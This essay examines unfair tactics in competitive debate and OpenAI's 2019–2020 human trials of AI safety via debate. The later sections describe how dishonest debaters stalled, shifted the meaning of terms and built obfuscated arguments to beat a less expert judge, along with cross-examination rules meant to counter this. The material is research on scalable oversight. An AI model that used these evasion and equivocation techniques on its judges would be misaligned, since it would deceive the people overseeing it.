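Judges can also change the penalty. The headings of one student's *Comprehensive Theory File*, from the 2022–23 season, list arguments for and against two such changes. One is to "drop the argument, not the debater", so that a debater who reads an unfair counterplan would lose only the counterplan. The other, known as a reverse voting issue, would award the round to a debater for defeating a complaint.

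Dropping the argument seems the better remedy in most cases because it removes the unfair advantage and leaves the original question to be decided. A reverse voting issue would make frivolous complaints risky, but honest ones too. A debater might even prepare an excellent defense, break a minor rule on purpose, and hope that the opponent complains.

### Conceded claims and tricks

By convention, a claim that the opponent doesn't answer in time is called dropped or conceded, and it counts as true for the rest of the round. This stops judges from supplying answers that a debater failed to give, and it narrows the dispute. If both debaters accept that executions cost more than imprisonment, the judge doesn't have to investigate prison budgets. The convention also enforces what Jacobs calls the obligation of rejoinder, the duty to respond to the other side's arguments. But debaters may leave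 a claim unanswered because they agree with it, run out of time or fail to notice it, and the convention treats all of these alike. OpenAI's experimenters later had to deal with conceded objections in debates about physics.

"Tricks" exploit this convention. A trick is a very short claim, often buried in other material, that decides the round if the opponent misses it. An affirmative debater might slip in the sentence "evaluate the debate after the first speech". Nobody believes a judge should do this, but if the negative doesn't answer it, the rule stands and the affirmative wins, because only the affirmative had spoken by then.

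Other tricks rely on definitions. On the death penalty resolution, the affirmative could say that a truly just society contains no murderers, so it would never have anyone to execute. This makes the resolution true by definition and the evidence about real prisons irrelevant. The negative could easily answer that the resolution is about how a society should punish the crimes it has, but it would first have to notice the argument.

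A debater who makes many short claims has an advantage over the opponent who must answer them. Suppose a negative debater reads 30 tricks at five seconds each, using two and a half of their seven minutes. If the affirmative needs ten seconds to answer each one, they need five minutes, but their next speech is only four minutes long. Even with unlimited time, an opponent who catches each trick with a probability of 95% will miss at least one of 20 tricks about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the misses are independent). A debater who uses enough tricks can therefore win most rounds, even if none of the tricks would persuade anyone.

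Some students argue that tricks force debaters to think on their feet, because nobody can prepare answers to all of them, and help students from small schools compete against teams with years of accumulated research. These arguments have some merit, especially for students who can't afford research staff and coaching. But debaters could get the same practice from surprising arguments delivered openly, and hiding a sentence in a long block of text adds only the chance that the opponent will miss it.

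Judges already make exceptions to the convention. Most would reject "the sky is blue, vote affirmative" even if nobody answered it, because the conclusion doesn't follow. Under guidance for Lincoln-Douglas judges from the early 2000s, dropping an insignificant argument also wasn't enough to lose a round. This helps with silly claims but not with unanswered claims that would be very significant if true, and debaters design tricks to look like such claims.

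### Testing the resolution or comparing two worlds

How well a trick works also depends on what the judge thinks the debate is about. Under "truth testing", the affirmative has to prove the resolution and the negative has to prevent that. Nelson argues that this gives the negative almost unlimited skeptical objections. For example, if nobody can know moral truths, or if human reason is unreliable, the affirmative hasn't proved that the death penalty is unjust. The negative can raise these objections to any resolution without researching the topic.

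Nelson would have the judge compare a world in which people live by the value judgment in the resolution with one in which they live by a competing judgment, and vote for the more desirable world. Arguing that moral knowledge is impossible, or that the resolution is true by definition, doesn't show that either world is better. Each debater therefore needs a positive reason to prefer their own side.

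Barnes keeps truth as the test but divides the burden equally. The affirmative has to show that the resolution is more likely true than false, and the negative has to show that it is more likely false than true, not just raise doubts about the affirmative's case. Barnes suggests that judges imagine having no prior beliefs about the resolution, then ask whether the round as a whole would have made them more inclined to believe or disbelieve it.

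This seems to answer much of Nelson's complaint. A general doubt about human reason supports "false" no more than it supports "true". An argument that justice doesn't exist would still count, but the debater would have to convince an unbiased audience of it, which is far harder than reading it out and hoping the opponent doesn't answer. If a judge applies truth testing together with the conceded-claim convention, however, one unanswered sentence can establish that the resolution is false, and evidence about the topic can't outweigh it.

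Comparing worlds also has a drawback that matters outside competitions, because a belief can be good for people without being true. People who use a bridge might be happier believing that it is safe, but their happiness is no evidence that it is. Nelson's test suits moral resolutions, where the consequences of living by a rule are often part of the argument for it, but Barnes's test is better for most questions that people would put to AI debaters.

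Neither test ends arguments about procedure. Nelson has to say who wins a tie, and suggests it should be the debater whose position is closer to present practice. He adds that the debaters can argue about whose position is closer.

### What is known about outcomes

Complaints about these arguments are much more common than counts of how often they win. One experienced judge has posted a log of 135 votes in Lincoln-Douglas rounds, nearly all from 2021 to 2024, with a short reason for 113 of them. By a rough count, 17 (15%) of those reasons mention a dispute over topicality or theory. In at least five of the 17, the debater who complained about a rule lost. Another 15 or so votes went to debaters who ran a kritik. Three reasons give little more than the name of the winning moral theory, such as Kant's, and one vote went to a debater who argued for skepticism. Most of the rest compare the advantages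 and disadvantages of what each side proposed.

If these figures are typical, arguments about rules decide a significant minority of rounds on the national circuit. They may not be, since the notes are only a few words long and debaters choose arguments they expect a particular judge to like. A judge known for enjoying tricks would have a very different log.

A review of recordings of every semifinal and final from 2015 to 2023 at the Tournament of Champions, an elite national event, found critical theory, the usual source of kritiks, in almost half of the Lincoln-Douglas rounds. This count covers more judges but only the best debaters, and it includes rounds in which the debater using critical theory lost.

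More data exist on which side wins. In *LD Debate Side Bias Analysis*, Sachin Shah (as inventshah) published a program that collects results from Tabroom, a website for running tournaments, and calculates the negative's win rate on each topic. It then uses a two-sided one-proportion z-test to measure how surprising that rate would be if each side had an equal chance of winning. Shah used the program for a series of articles in 2018 and 2019.

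In the judge's log, the negative won 73 of the 135 votes, or 54.1%. The test statistic is z = (0.541 − 0.5)/√(0.25/135), or about 0.95, and a fair coin would give a result at least this uneven about a third of the time. A rate of 54% would need roughly 600 votes to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, which is why collecting results automatically from many tournaments is useful. Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer assembled twelve years of rounds from the college version of the format to test for the same bias, according to UNLV, their university.

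An advantage for the negative side wouldn't show that theory or tricks caused it. Barnes blames the speech times, since the affirmative's four-minute speech falls between negative speeches of seven and six minutes. Both sides can also use theory, so it could decide many rounds while leaving the win rates even. To measure theory's effect, researchers would need to record the reason for each decision as well as the winner.

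Many of the people who describe the problem have a stake in it. DebateDrills sells coaching, and Alston and Timmons defend arguments that the students they coach make in rounds. James Fishback, who criticized ideological judging on a podcast from FIRE, a free-speech group, had founded a rival tournament organization. They may all be right, but their examples tend to be the most memorable rounds, and nobody has checked how common such rounds are.

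### What judges and leagues have tried

The simplest response is for judges to reject these arguments. Some judges ask in their published paradigms for slow speech and for evidence that a debater's side upholds its value and criterion. In one round from the log of 135 votes, a debater proposed a rule that speakers must be "loud" and "understandable", and the judge rejected the argument partly on grounds of reasonability. The debater who appears to have made it received 27.1 speaker points, compared with an average of about 28.7, though the low score may have had other causes.

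Some debaters object that a judge who refuses an argument is intervening in the round. DebateDrills replies that judges always have to decide whether an answer is good enough, and that debaters should adapt. This reply is convincing if judges publish their limits in advance. But tournaments often let debaters rank the judges, so debaters who like tricks can avoid judges who refuse to vote for tricks. If only a few judges refuse, they may change who hears these arguments more than how many debaters make them.

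The National Forensic League (now the National Speech and Debate Association) has tried to influence judging through its rules. Its board sets them and often consults advisory committees, according to the league's *Competition Events Guide* (2011). By 2008, the league had adopted a description of Lincoln-Douglas that rejects absolute proof and favors whoever proves their side "more valid as a general principle". This comes close to what Barnes had asked for. He had also wanted to move a minute from the affirmative's opening speech to its four-minute speech, but the league kept the existing speech times.

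The new description seems to have had little effect on the national circuit. Nelson quoted it in 2008 while complaining that many coaches, students and judges still treated the resolution as a statement to prove or disprove. A student competitor later wrote in debate notes that the league's rules make kritiks, theory and counterplans illegitimate, but that nobody follows them. This evidence is anecdotal, and the student was looking for an argument to use in debates. Still, a rule will have little effect if the judge who should enforce it prefers the practice it forbids.

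Leagues can also change who judges. NCFCA's *Lincoln-Douglas Value Debate Judge Helps*, written for the volunteer judges of a Christian league, has a section on what judges should not consider when choosing a winner. Public Forum, a format with two students on each side, goes further: according to its ballot, debaters should be clear to a "non-specialist citizen judge". Neither side may offer a formal plan or counterplan, which removes many of the disputes that produce theory arguments.

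Public Forum probably discourages kritiks and tricks. A commenter on Slow Boring, a politics newsletter, wrote that inexperienced parents judge most Public Forum rounds, so critical theory doesn't work there even at national tournaments. The commenter added that the format's elite events have different judges and norms. The effect of parent judges fits the incentives, since a parent who has never heard of the conceded-claim convention is unlikely to decide a round because a debater left one sentence unanswered. But nobody seems to have measured the judges' effect by comparing similar debates with and without specialist judges.

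Using lay judges may not change most verdicts. In the British Parliamentary comparison, the winners chosen by lay panels correlated with those chosen by experienced ones. When lay and experienced judges disagree, the lay judges won't always be better. A parent judging a round will probably ignore the claim that the debate ended after the first speech, but may also see nothing wrong with three counterplans that the negative abandons once the affirmative answers them.

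## Squirrels: unfair definitions in parliamentary debate

In British Parliamentary debate, the format used at the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), the rules let the opening speaker decide what the motion means. Each debate has four teams of two. Two government teams argue for the motion, and two opposition teams argue against it. The teams learn the motion 15 minutes before the debate and can't get outside help. The eight speakers then talk for seven minutes each, and the judges rank the teams from first to fourth.

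Motions are short, so someone has to define them. "This House would privatise education" leaves open whether the motion covers primary schools and who would own them. If every team chose its own reading, they might spend an hour arguing about different policies. The first speaker, called the prime minister, therefore chooses one, and everyone debates it even if they understood the words differently. According to WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), whose text dates from the 2015 championship in Malaysia, one fair definition of this motion is making all universities independent companies.

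A squirrel is a definition that makes the opening side's case too easy. Suppose the motion is "This House would dissolve the police", and the prime minister defines "the police" as the rock band The Police. The opposition has spent its 15 minutes of preparation on crime and has no arguments ready about the band. Few judges would accept this definition. A subtler prime minister would keep the ordinary meaning of "police" but exempt any case in which officers have to uphold the law. The proposal would still sound radical, but the police would keep doing most of their work, and the opposition would have little to oppose. This resembles a motte-and-bailey, except that the speaker retreats to the easier claim before anyone attacks the harder one.

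### When a definition is unfair

Under the 2015 rules, a definition is invalid in only two cases. The first is when it contradicts the words of the motion. If the motion is to place tolls on all roads, the prime minister can't propose tolls on major motorways alone. The second is when it leaves out many cases that the motion's words seem to cover. For example, a government defending community service in place of prisons can't limit the proposal to young, non-violent offenders, because most prisoners are neither.

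Restricting a motion to one country or region usually fails the second test, since WUDC is an international tournament. Moving it to another time usually fails too, so on a motion to allow abortion, the prime minister can't make the debate about whether the judges in *Roe v. Wade* decided correctly in 1973. The prime minister can leave out unusual cases, such as burns victims in a ban on cosmetic surgery, but limiting that ban to children would be a squirrel.

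WUDC treats vagueness as a separate and lesser fault. A prime minister who never explains who would carry out a policy has a less persuasive case, but the definition stands. Opponents can ask for details or assume something reasonable.

The second test is hard to apply. In the privatization example, a definition that covers only universities counts as fair, even though most education takes place in schools and the definition leaves out most of what the motion seems to be about. The rules also describe the test in two ways. In one passage, leaving out many cases is enough to make a definition invalid, but a later passage also requires the omission to unbalance the debate. Perhaps the universities definition is acceptable because both sides would still have plenty to say.

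The first version seems better for finding the truth, because a demand for balance can rule out an accurate definition, as in the earlier example of a drug's safety with alcohol. A judge who asks only which cases a definition leaves out can still catch the exception for upholding the law.

Debaters in Australia and Asia developed their own rules. The Australian Debating Federation published a handbook in 1992, and the Australasian university association adopted it as its official rules. Over the 1990s the association grew from three countries to include India, Japan, Malaysia and several others. In 1997 key concepts from the handbook entered the rules of a world championship.

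The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), a competition for national school teams, rely more on reasonableness. The side proposing the motion should debate its obvious meaning. If the motion has no obvious meaning, that side may choose a possible one that allows a reasonable debate. In both cases, an ordinary intelligent person should be able to accept the definition. Tautological definitions are not allowed because they leave the other side nothing to argue. This rule would exclude the Lincoln-Douglas trick of defining a just society as one with no murderers to execute.

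World Schools debaters also have more freedom to soften absolute words like "all" if a literal reading would prevent a reasonable debate. Judges make a similar allowance. According to a National Speech & Debate Association briefing, the opposition must show that an absolute motion is false in a significant minority of cases, so one strange exception isn't enough. This is closer to how people talk. Someone who says that all the shops are closed on Sunday isn't lying just because a petrol station is open. But judges must also decide how far a speaker can soften "all" before the motion becomes a different one.

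### Challenging the definition

At WUDC, normally only the opening opposition team can challenge a definition. It can do so in the opposition leader's speech or by interrupting the prime minister with a point of information, which is a comment or question of up to 15 seconds. The challenger has to argue that the definition fails one of the two tests. A definition doesn't fail just because it is unexpected or goes against the spirit of the motion, although debaters often loosely call such definitions "squirrels".

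The opposition leader can then complain about the definition but debate it anyway, or replace it with a better one and argue against that. A leader who replaces it would be wise to add an "even if" argument that the government would be wrong under its own definition too. WUDC illustrates the possible outcomes with the motion "This House would allow prisoners to vote".

| Prime minister's definition | Opposition leader's response | What the judge should conclude |
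|---|---|---|
| Prisoners may take part in elections | Assumes that imprisoned children could vote | The assumption is unreasonable and earns no credit, and the team may lose some |
| Prisoners may take part in elections | Calls the definition illegitimate because it may include murderers | The definition is valid, but the opposition can argue that murderers shouldn't vote |
| Only prisoners with less than a week left to serve may vote | Objects, but debates it anyway | The objection is correct, and the prime minister should lose credit |
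| Wrongly accused prisoners may vote after their release | Replaces it with votes for actual prisoners | The replacement stands, and later speakers should debate it |

A government team whose definition is successfully challenged loses credit for it but can still beat teams with worse arguments, because a breach of its duties doesn't automatically put a team last. In topicality debates, by contrast, a plan outside the resolution normally loses whatever its merits. The milder penalty in parliamentary debate gives the opposition less reason to make far-fetched complaints, because it still has to win on the substance, but it also gives the government less reason to avoid squirrels.

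Judges aren't supposed to challenge a definition themselves. If the opposition leader doesn't object, the debate continues on the prime minister's terms, and the remaining teams can change those terms only in extreme cases, such as when the definition is tautological or impossible to argue against. The second opposition team may therefore have to debate a squirrel that the first failed to challenge. The second government team is in a similar position, since it gets little credit for contradicting the first, even though the two teams compete for rank. If a later team does change the terms, judges assess each team on the debate as it stood when that team spoke.

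Challenges also take time. An opposition leader who spends 90 seconds explaining what is wrong with a definition uses more than a fifth of a seven-minute speech. WUDC calls challenges a "last resort" and often advises teams to debate even an invalid definition. A point of information uses the prime minister's time instead, but the prime minister can refuse it, even if it is called a "point of clarification".

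The time it takes to challenge a squirrel can make squirrels worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a squirrel gains the opening government an average of 0.4 ranking points if nobody challenges it and loses them 0.6 if someone challenges it successfully. If q is the chance of a successful challenge, the squirrel helps on average when 0.4(1 − q) > 0.6q, which means q < 0.4. The opposition may know that the definition is unfair and still decide that an objection isn't worth 90 seconds. Judges could deter some squirrels by penalizing them more heavily, but this would also punish a prime minister who made an honest mistake. The Law Society of Scotland's *2024/2025 Judges Guidance*, written for a schools tournament, recommends heavy penalties for definitions that leave no room for rebuttal.

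### The ordinary intelligent voter

WUDC judges decide who was persuasive by imagining an "ordinary intelligent voter". This voter reads newspapers carefully but has no specialist knowledge, comes from no particular country, and starts the debate with no view on the motion. They can follow a complicated argument if someone explains it, and they don't fall for sophistry. WUDC concedes that few, if any, real people are like this.

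Because of the last quality, a judge can't excuse a bad decision by saying that the argument was nonsense but an ordinary voter would have believed it. The voter is a standard for the judge to meet, and judges who think they are much cleverer than the voter are probably wrong. A judge assessing a definition should therefore ask whether a sensible person who heard the motion would recognize the prime minister's version of it.

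The standard also limits technical language. If a speaker says "economic efficiency" without explaining it, judges should understand the phrase as a layperson would. An economist can't rely on a narrower sense and later claim to have proved something about the ordinary one. They can explain the technical meaning, but doing so lets the other teams notice the difference.

Some tactics that work in Lincoln-Douglas would do badly before this voter. An unanswered argument is only as strong as it was when the speaker made it, so a wildly implausible claim remains weak even if everyone ignores it. Teams can argue about which standard the judge should use, as Lincoln-Douglas debaters do with their criteria, but judges should rarely discard everything outside the winning standard. If the opposition argued convincingly, on a motion to invade North Korea, that war is always wrong, the practical benefits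 of an invasion would count for much less, but still for something. This is close to the weighing that Nelson wanted.

It is hard to know how well real judges imitate the voter. Across the European championships from 2001 to 2013 and the 2013 world championship, men averaged 1.2 more speaker points a round than women. Unequal experience or other differences may explain part of the gap, so it doesn't measure bias directly. But judges who are influenced by who is speaking may also find a definition more reasonable when it comes from a confident speaker or a famous university's team.

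### Safeguards outside the debate

At WUDC, a group of senior judges called the adjudication core writes the motions, not the debaters. A debater who doesn't know a word in the motion can ask one of these judges for a simple definition but no other help. If the adjudication core wants a narrow debate, it is supposed to say so in the motion. A motion that mentions no country is therefore presumably not limited to one country, which gives the prime minister less excuse for defining it that way.

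Organizers can also show an information slide with the motion to give background or define a term. For a motion about "dissolving the police", they might use a slide to explain that a city would close its police department and assign its duties to other agencies. At World Schools, the slide is part of the motion, and WSDC asks judges to know the exact wording so they can tell whether a definition is reasonable. A slide is probably the least disruptive protection against squirrels because it takes no speaking time and favors neither side. But it only works for ambiguities that someone foresaw, and a long slide can itself contain phrases to argue about.

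A panel of judges usually decides each debate. Until 2022, World Schools used independent ballots, with three judges at WSDC deciding separately. WSDC's *Conferral Judging* describes the replacement system, in which judges use their notes to reach an early decision and then discuss the debate. WUDC panels also discuss the debate, and vote only if they can't agree on a ranking.

Discussion among judges could help with squirrels, because a squirrel often depends on a single phrase. Suppose each of three judges has a 60% chance of writing down an exception exactly as the prime minister worded it. If their chances are independent, at least two will have the wording 65% of the time, while at least one will have it 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³) and can read it to the others. But one confident judge can also persuade the others of a mistake. Recording each judge's decision before the discussion would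 show how often discussion changed the result, and in which direction.

Organizers also try to improve the judges. In most WUDC preliminary rounds, judges explain their decision to the teams, and debaters give feedback on the judges. According to debateUP's *Manual para debatientes y personas juezas*, a Spanish-language rulebook for a university league in December 2025, organizers of the 2019 European championship created a scale for rating judges. Feedback should discourage careless decisions, but a team that has just lost because of its definition isn't a neutral critic. An alternative is training, such as the 2021 WUDC program, which covers topics that its organizers considered essential but said "suffer from lack of consistency".

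WUDC overhauled its manual that year, and the edition now in force is for the 2026 championship in Sofia. The Spanish rulebook, which draws on the overhauled version, still has separate sections on squirrels, vague definitions and challenges, so the problem has evidently persisted despite the rewriting.

### What results could reveal

The 2015 rules call definitional challenges "incredibly rare" but give no count. Challenges could be rare because the rules deter squirrels, or because teams put up with squirrels to save time. No published figures seem to show which explanation is right, or how often panels split over a definition.

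Organizers can at least test whether a motion was balanced. The four teams in a WUDC debate receive 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so each position should average 1.5 if all are equally strong. Suppose that 100 rooms debate a motion and the opening government averages 1.8. The standard deviation of a single result is √1.25, or about 1.12, which makes the standard error about 0.11 and z = (1.8 − 1.5)/0.11, or roughly 2.7. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But the motion as written might have favored the government, or prime ministers might have defined it in their own favor. An even result wouldn't rule out squirrels either, because unfair definitions could have offset a motion that put the government at a disadvantage.

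Researchers could learn more by comparing rooms. Every room at WUDC debates the same motion in a given round, but each has its own prime minister and definition. Researchers could record the definitions, ask people who hadn't seen the results to rate how many cases each one left out, and check whether narrower definitions earned more points. They would need to control for team strength, since weak teams may be more tempted to squirrel and would have done badly anyway.

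## OpenAI's physics debates with human debaters, 2019 to 2020

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates of the kind Irving and Askell had proposed, with people standing in for the AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe how dishonest debaters escaped refutation and how the team changed the rules in response. This seems to be the earliest close record of definitional maneuvers in AI debate research. (Beth Barnes is not the philosopher of the same surname who wrote about Lincoln-Douglas.)

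The team reasoned that a layperson who pays a physicist for answers that look good will get careless answers. If some set of rules let human experts earn more by answering honestly, similar rules might work for training an AI that knows more physics than any judge. There would be little reason to expect rules to work on AI if none worked on people.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount. One debater defended the right answer and stayed honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. Judges had up to ten minutes, and the team wanted them to be right more than 90% of the time.

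That target replaced a more conventional plan to show transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines, one in which workers got no help and one in which they read a single explanation for a right or wrong answer. But the workers rushed. The team then tried clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, and even these judges weren't reliable. A 90% target was quicker to check than a small statistical advantage, and meeting it would suggest that honesty had a systematic advantage.

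Barnes and colleagues published rules and excerpts, but not how often judges were right. In at least one debate, Beth Barnes wrote both sides. The record is therefore good evidence that a clever debater can find these maneuvers, but weak evidence about how often the maneuvers win. The team also wanted questions with one clearly right answer, and hoped to reword any that turned out to have a second reasonable reading, so the debates are little help in judging cases where an honest debater should challenge the wording.

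### Evasion and control of the framework

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or complained that they were too imprecise to answer. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, suggested one possible meaning, and asked a question of their own. According to Barnes and colleagues, this debater was stalling.

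The clarification requested would not have changed the answer, because floating ice displaces its own weight however its density varies. But the request sounds reasonable, and a judge who knew little physics could hardly object to it. Judges also lost track of which objections still needed a reply, and debaters tended to repeat the most persuasive part of their case instead of examining a disagreement.

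Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making claims that were individually true. For example, a debater could propose comparing the volume of the ice with the volume of its meltwater. This comparison is misleading because some of the ice was above the surface and displaced no water, but it seems to show that the water level will fall, since ice does take up more room than its meltwater.

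Honest debaters did worse when they had to use their statements to attack such a framework than when they could present their own. A value criterion in Lincoln-Douglas debate gives a similar advantage, since it determines which facts matter before anyone disputes them. The team responded by having both debaters write at the same time, each making a positive case and attacking the other's. This stops one side from setting the framework by going first, but the judge still has to choose between two frameworks.

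### The iceberg's displacement

The team next tried formats that forced a debater to defend one particular claim. These had a different problem, because the debater could reinterpret the claim.

A dishonest debater who wants to prove a false claim Y can argue that X is true and that X implies Y, where X has two reasonable readings. X₁ is true but doesn't imply Y, while X₂ implies Y but is false. If the opponent attacks X, the debater claims to have meant X₁. If the opponent attacks the step from X to Y, the debater claims to have meant X₂. Barnes and colleagues compare this to a motte-and-bailey, though here the wording stays the same and only its meaning changes, which makes it equivocation.

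In one of the physics debates, a debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. Here X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over". To use invented numbers, suppose the iceberg weighs 900 kg and so displaces 900 liters of water, and that water fills the hole when the air leaves.

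| Volume below the waterline (invented numbers) | Ice | Trapped air | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the air escapes | 800 liters | 100 liters | 900 liters |
| After the air escapes | 900 liters | 0 liters | 900 liters |

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement rises by 100 liters, so X is true. But the water spills only if the total displacement rises, and it doesn't. "Displacement" was ambiguous too. It could mean the volume under the waterline or the displacement caused by the iceberg's weight, and it could include displaced air as well as water. The choice of meaning could change whether a sentence about the iceberg was correct.

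A judge can't solve this by ruling against whoever speaks ambiguously, because honest debaters do too. Neither side can define every term in a few hundred characters. Such a rule would also let a losing debater easily argue that the opponent broke it, since almost any short statement about displacement can be read in more than one way.

The honest debater can explain the trick by showing that the opponent used one meaning earlier and is defending another now, but this takes up a lot of space. Barnes and colleagues suggest a sentence for it that takes about 220 characters, and their later rules allowed 250 for all of a debater's objections in a round. They found that such explanations didn't work reliably. When the ambiguous term has only two meanings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent intends. This is harder when a concept needs more explanation than the judge has time to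 read, because every answer will leave some ambiguity.

### Narrowing the dispute

The main defense against evasion was recursion, in which each round examined one disputed point from the round before. Both debaters wrote an argument of two to four claims, then objected to parts of the other's argument. A debater either conceded or challenged each objection. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

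A conceded objection became part of the argument it was aimed at. If debaters conceded every objection, the debate ended, and the team told judges to assume that they would more likely than not have accepted each objection. Judges were also to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so they could believe anything both debaters accepted. These debaters had to decide whether to concede, whereas a tournament debater can concede a claim by overlooking it.

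Even so, Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this instruction was wrong. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning if they concede a weak objection, which the judge would reject 85% of the time. Challenging it would make the whole debate depend on that objection and cut their chance of winning to 85%, so they concede. The judge then treats the objection as probably right, even though it is probably wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning therefore has a reason to raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding. The right instruction and the debaters' decisions about when to concede depend on each other, and the team hadn't resolved this.

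By December 2020, the rules had changed further. Barnes and Christiano note in *Debate update* that people disagree about whether "the King of France is bald" is true or false, because France has no king. They therefore asked judges which of two answers to a question was better, not whether a claim was true. "More of the ice is underwater, but the total displacement is unchanged" is a better answer than "the displacement increases", even if the second is true in some sense. This rule weakens the defense that a statement was technically correct, but it also leaves the judge to decide what "better" means.

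Recursion had created another opening for dishonest debaters, who could make an argument in which every claim was true but the overall impression was misleading. The honest debater then had no false claim to pursue. Barnes and Christiano added to each round a question about which answer was better, given everything said in that round. An honest debater could then accept that ice takes up more room than its meltwater but dispute whether this shows that the water level falls.

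The researchers also had to stop debates from going in circles. When the rules chose at random which debater would pick the next topic, a dishonest debater could return to the same question every time they were chosen. The new rules deducted a small part of a debater's score for picking the next topic, and ended the debate if neither debater would accept the deduction.

To resolve disputes about the original puzzle, the team let debaters ask a "question-definer" what its wording meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judge. They saw neither the debate nor the answer, so they couldn't easily favor one side. This seems a good way to allow honest clarification, and it resembles the practice at WUDC, where debaters can ask a senior judge about an unfamiliar word. But it doesn't cover terms that debaters introduce themselves, such as "the iceberg's displacement".

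### Cross-examining a copy

For those terms, the team proposed cross-examining copies of the debaters. They would save a copy of an AI debater whenever it made a statement. The opponent could later ask that copy what the statement meant and quote its answer to the judge. The copy has no record of what happened after the statement, so it can't choose the meaning that suits the current dispute. A speaker answering questions in a policy debate, by contrast, can adapt every answer to what has happened so far.

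In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask a copy whether "displacement" covered both the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy usually answered "only the ice", the honest debater would accept that this displacement increases and attack the step from there to the overflow. If it usually answered "both", they would attack the claim that the displacement increases. If the answers varied, they could show the judge the contradiction.

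A copy might also refuse to answer, perhaps by calling the question badly framed. The honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, quote the refusal as a sign of evasiveness. Barnes and colleagues argue that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later. This is a sensible limit on attacks on wording, because a debater can reject a bad question but can't then benefit from either answer.

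The researchers illustrate the method with a debate about counting primes. The dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The dispute narrows to whether there are four or five primes up to 10. There are three up to 5 (2, 3 and 5), so the dishonest debater must claim two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" excludes 5, the only prime in that range is 7, so the claim is false. If it includes 5, the range has two primes, but the total counts 5 twice.

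Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater could use the inclusive meaning to defend the count and the exclusive meaning to defend the addition. The honest debater therefore asks for a definition in symbols. In the example, the answer is "greater than 5 and at most 10", so the honest debater attacks the count. If the answer had included 5, they would have attacked the addition. The 2018 proposal's debate about primes avoided this problem only because its ranges had precise boundaries.

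The rules allowed a debater to ask a copy of their opponent the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge whichever answer they chose. This helps expose a debater who has no settled meaning, but it could also hurt honest debaters. If an honest debater's copy gives a careless answer 5% of the time, the opponent has a 40% chance of getting at least one careless answer in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). The judge needs to see how often each answer came up, not just the worst one.

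People can't be copied, so the team had to approximate the method. In one version, a debater surprised by an opponent's answer could return to the round where the disputed term first appeared, get the opponent to commit to one meaning, and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back.

The other version used teams of two. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the same question. Alice's partner then guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins the debate. The researchers hadn't tested this version when they published the rules. Commenters soon noticed that a blind guess is right half the time. A liar with a 10% chance of persuading the judge could therefore raise their chance of winning to 50% by making a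 baseless challenge, so the rule against shifting definitions would have helped dishonest debaters win.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect cross-examination to help. In the mathematical analogy from 2018, ordinary debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. It can't settle problems beyond PSPACE because the judge has to read the transcript, and some of those problems involve objects too large to describe in it.

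Suppose a computation takes 2ⁿ steps and its memory contents, or "state", are too long for the judge to read. The dishonest debater falsely claims that the computation starts in state A, reaches B halfway, and ends in C. If the debater wrote out B in full, the claim about at least one half of the computation would have to be false, and the honest debater could pursue that half. But the judge sees only a short description of B, which fits many different states. The dishonest debater can use one of these states for the first half and another for the second, as the debater in the physics debate did with "displacement".

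With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate about single bits of any state. These copies don't know which half is under dispute. Their most common answers form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody has written it out. If that record ends in C, it must contain a wrong step, and the honest debater can trace that step to the few bits the judge needs to check. If the dishonest debater then changes one of those bits, the copies' earlier answers will contradict the change.

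This extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long. The gain is large in principle, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and an honest debater who knows how the opponent's copies would answer every question.

More recently, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge can decide a debate by reading only log₂(s) + 3 bits of it, if a circuit with s logic gates can solve the problem being debated. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. In a debate in ordinary language, a judge who reads so little depends heavily on each word having a fixed meaning.

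### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination didn't fix the physics debates, because the team ran into obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the false step, and this problem has nothing to do with wording.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody knows. An honest debater can show with a standard test that the number has smaller prime factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor RSA-2048. Cross-examination exposes debaters who change position, but it would not expose this one, because every word in the claims is clear and copies of the debater would answer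 every question consistently.

Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false: the second if A is true, since a true statement can't imply a false one, and the first if A is false. The debater can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and an opponent who picks one at random will almost certainly pick a true one.

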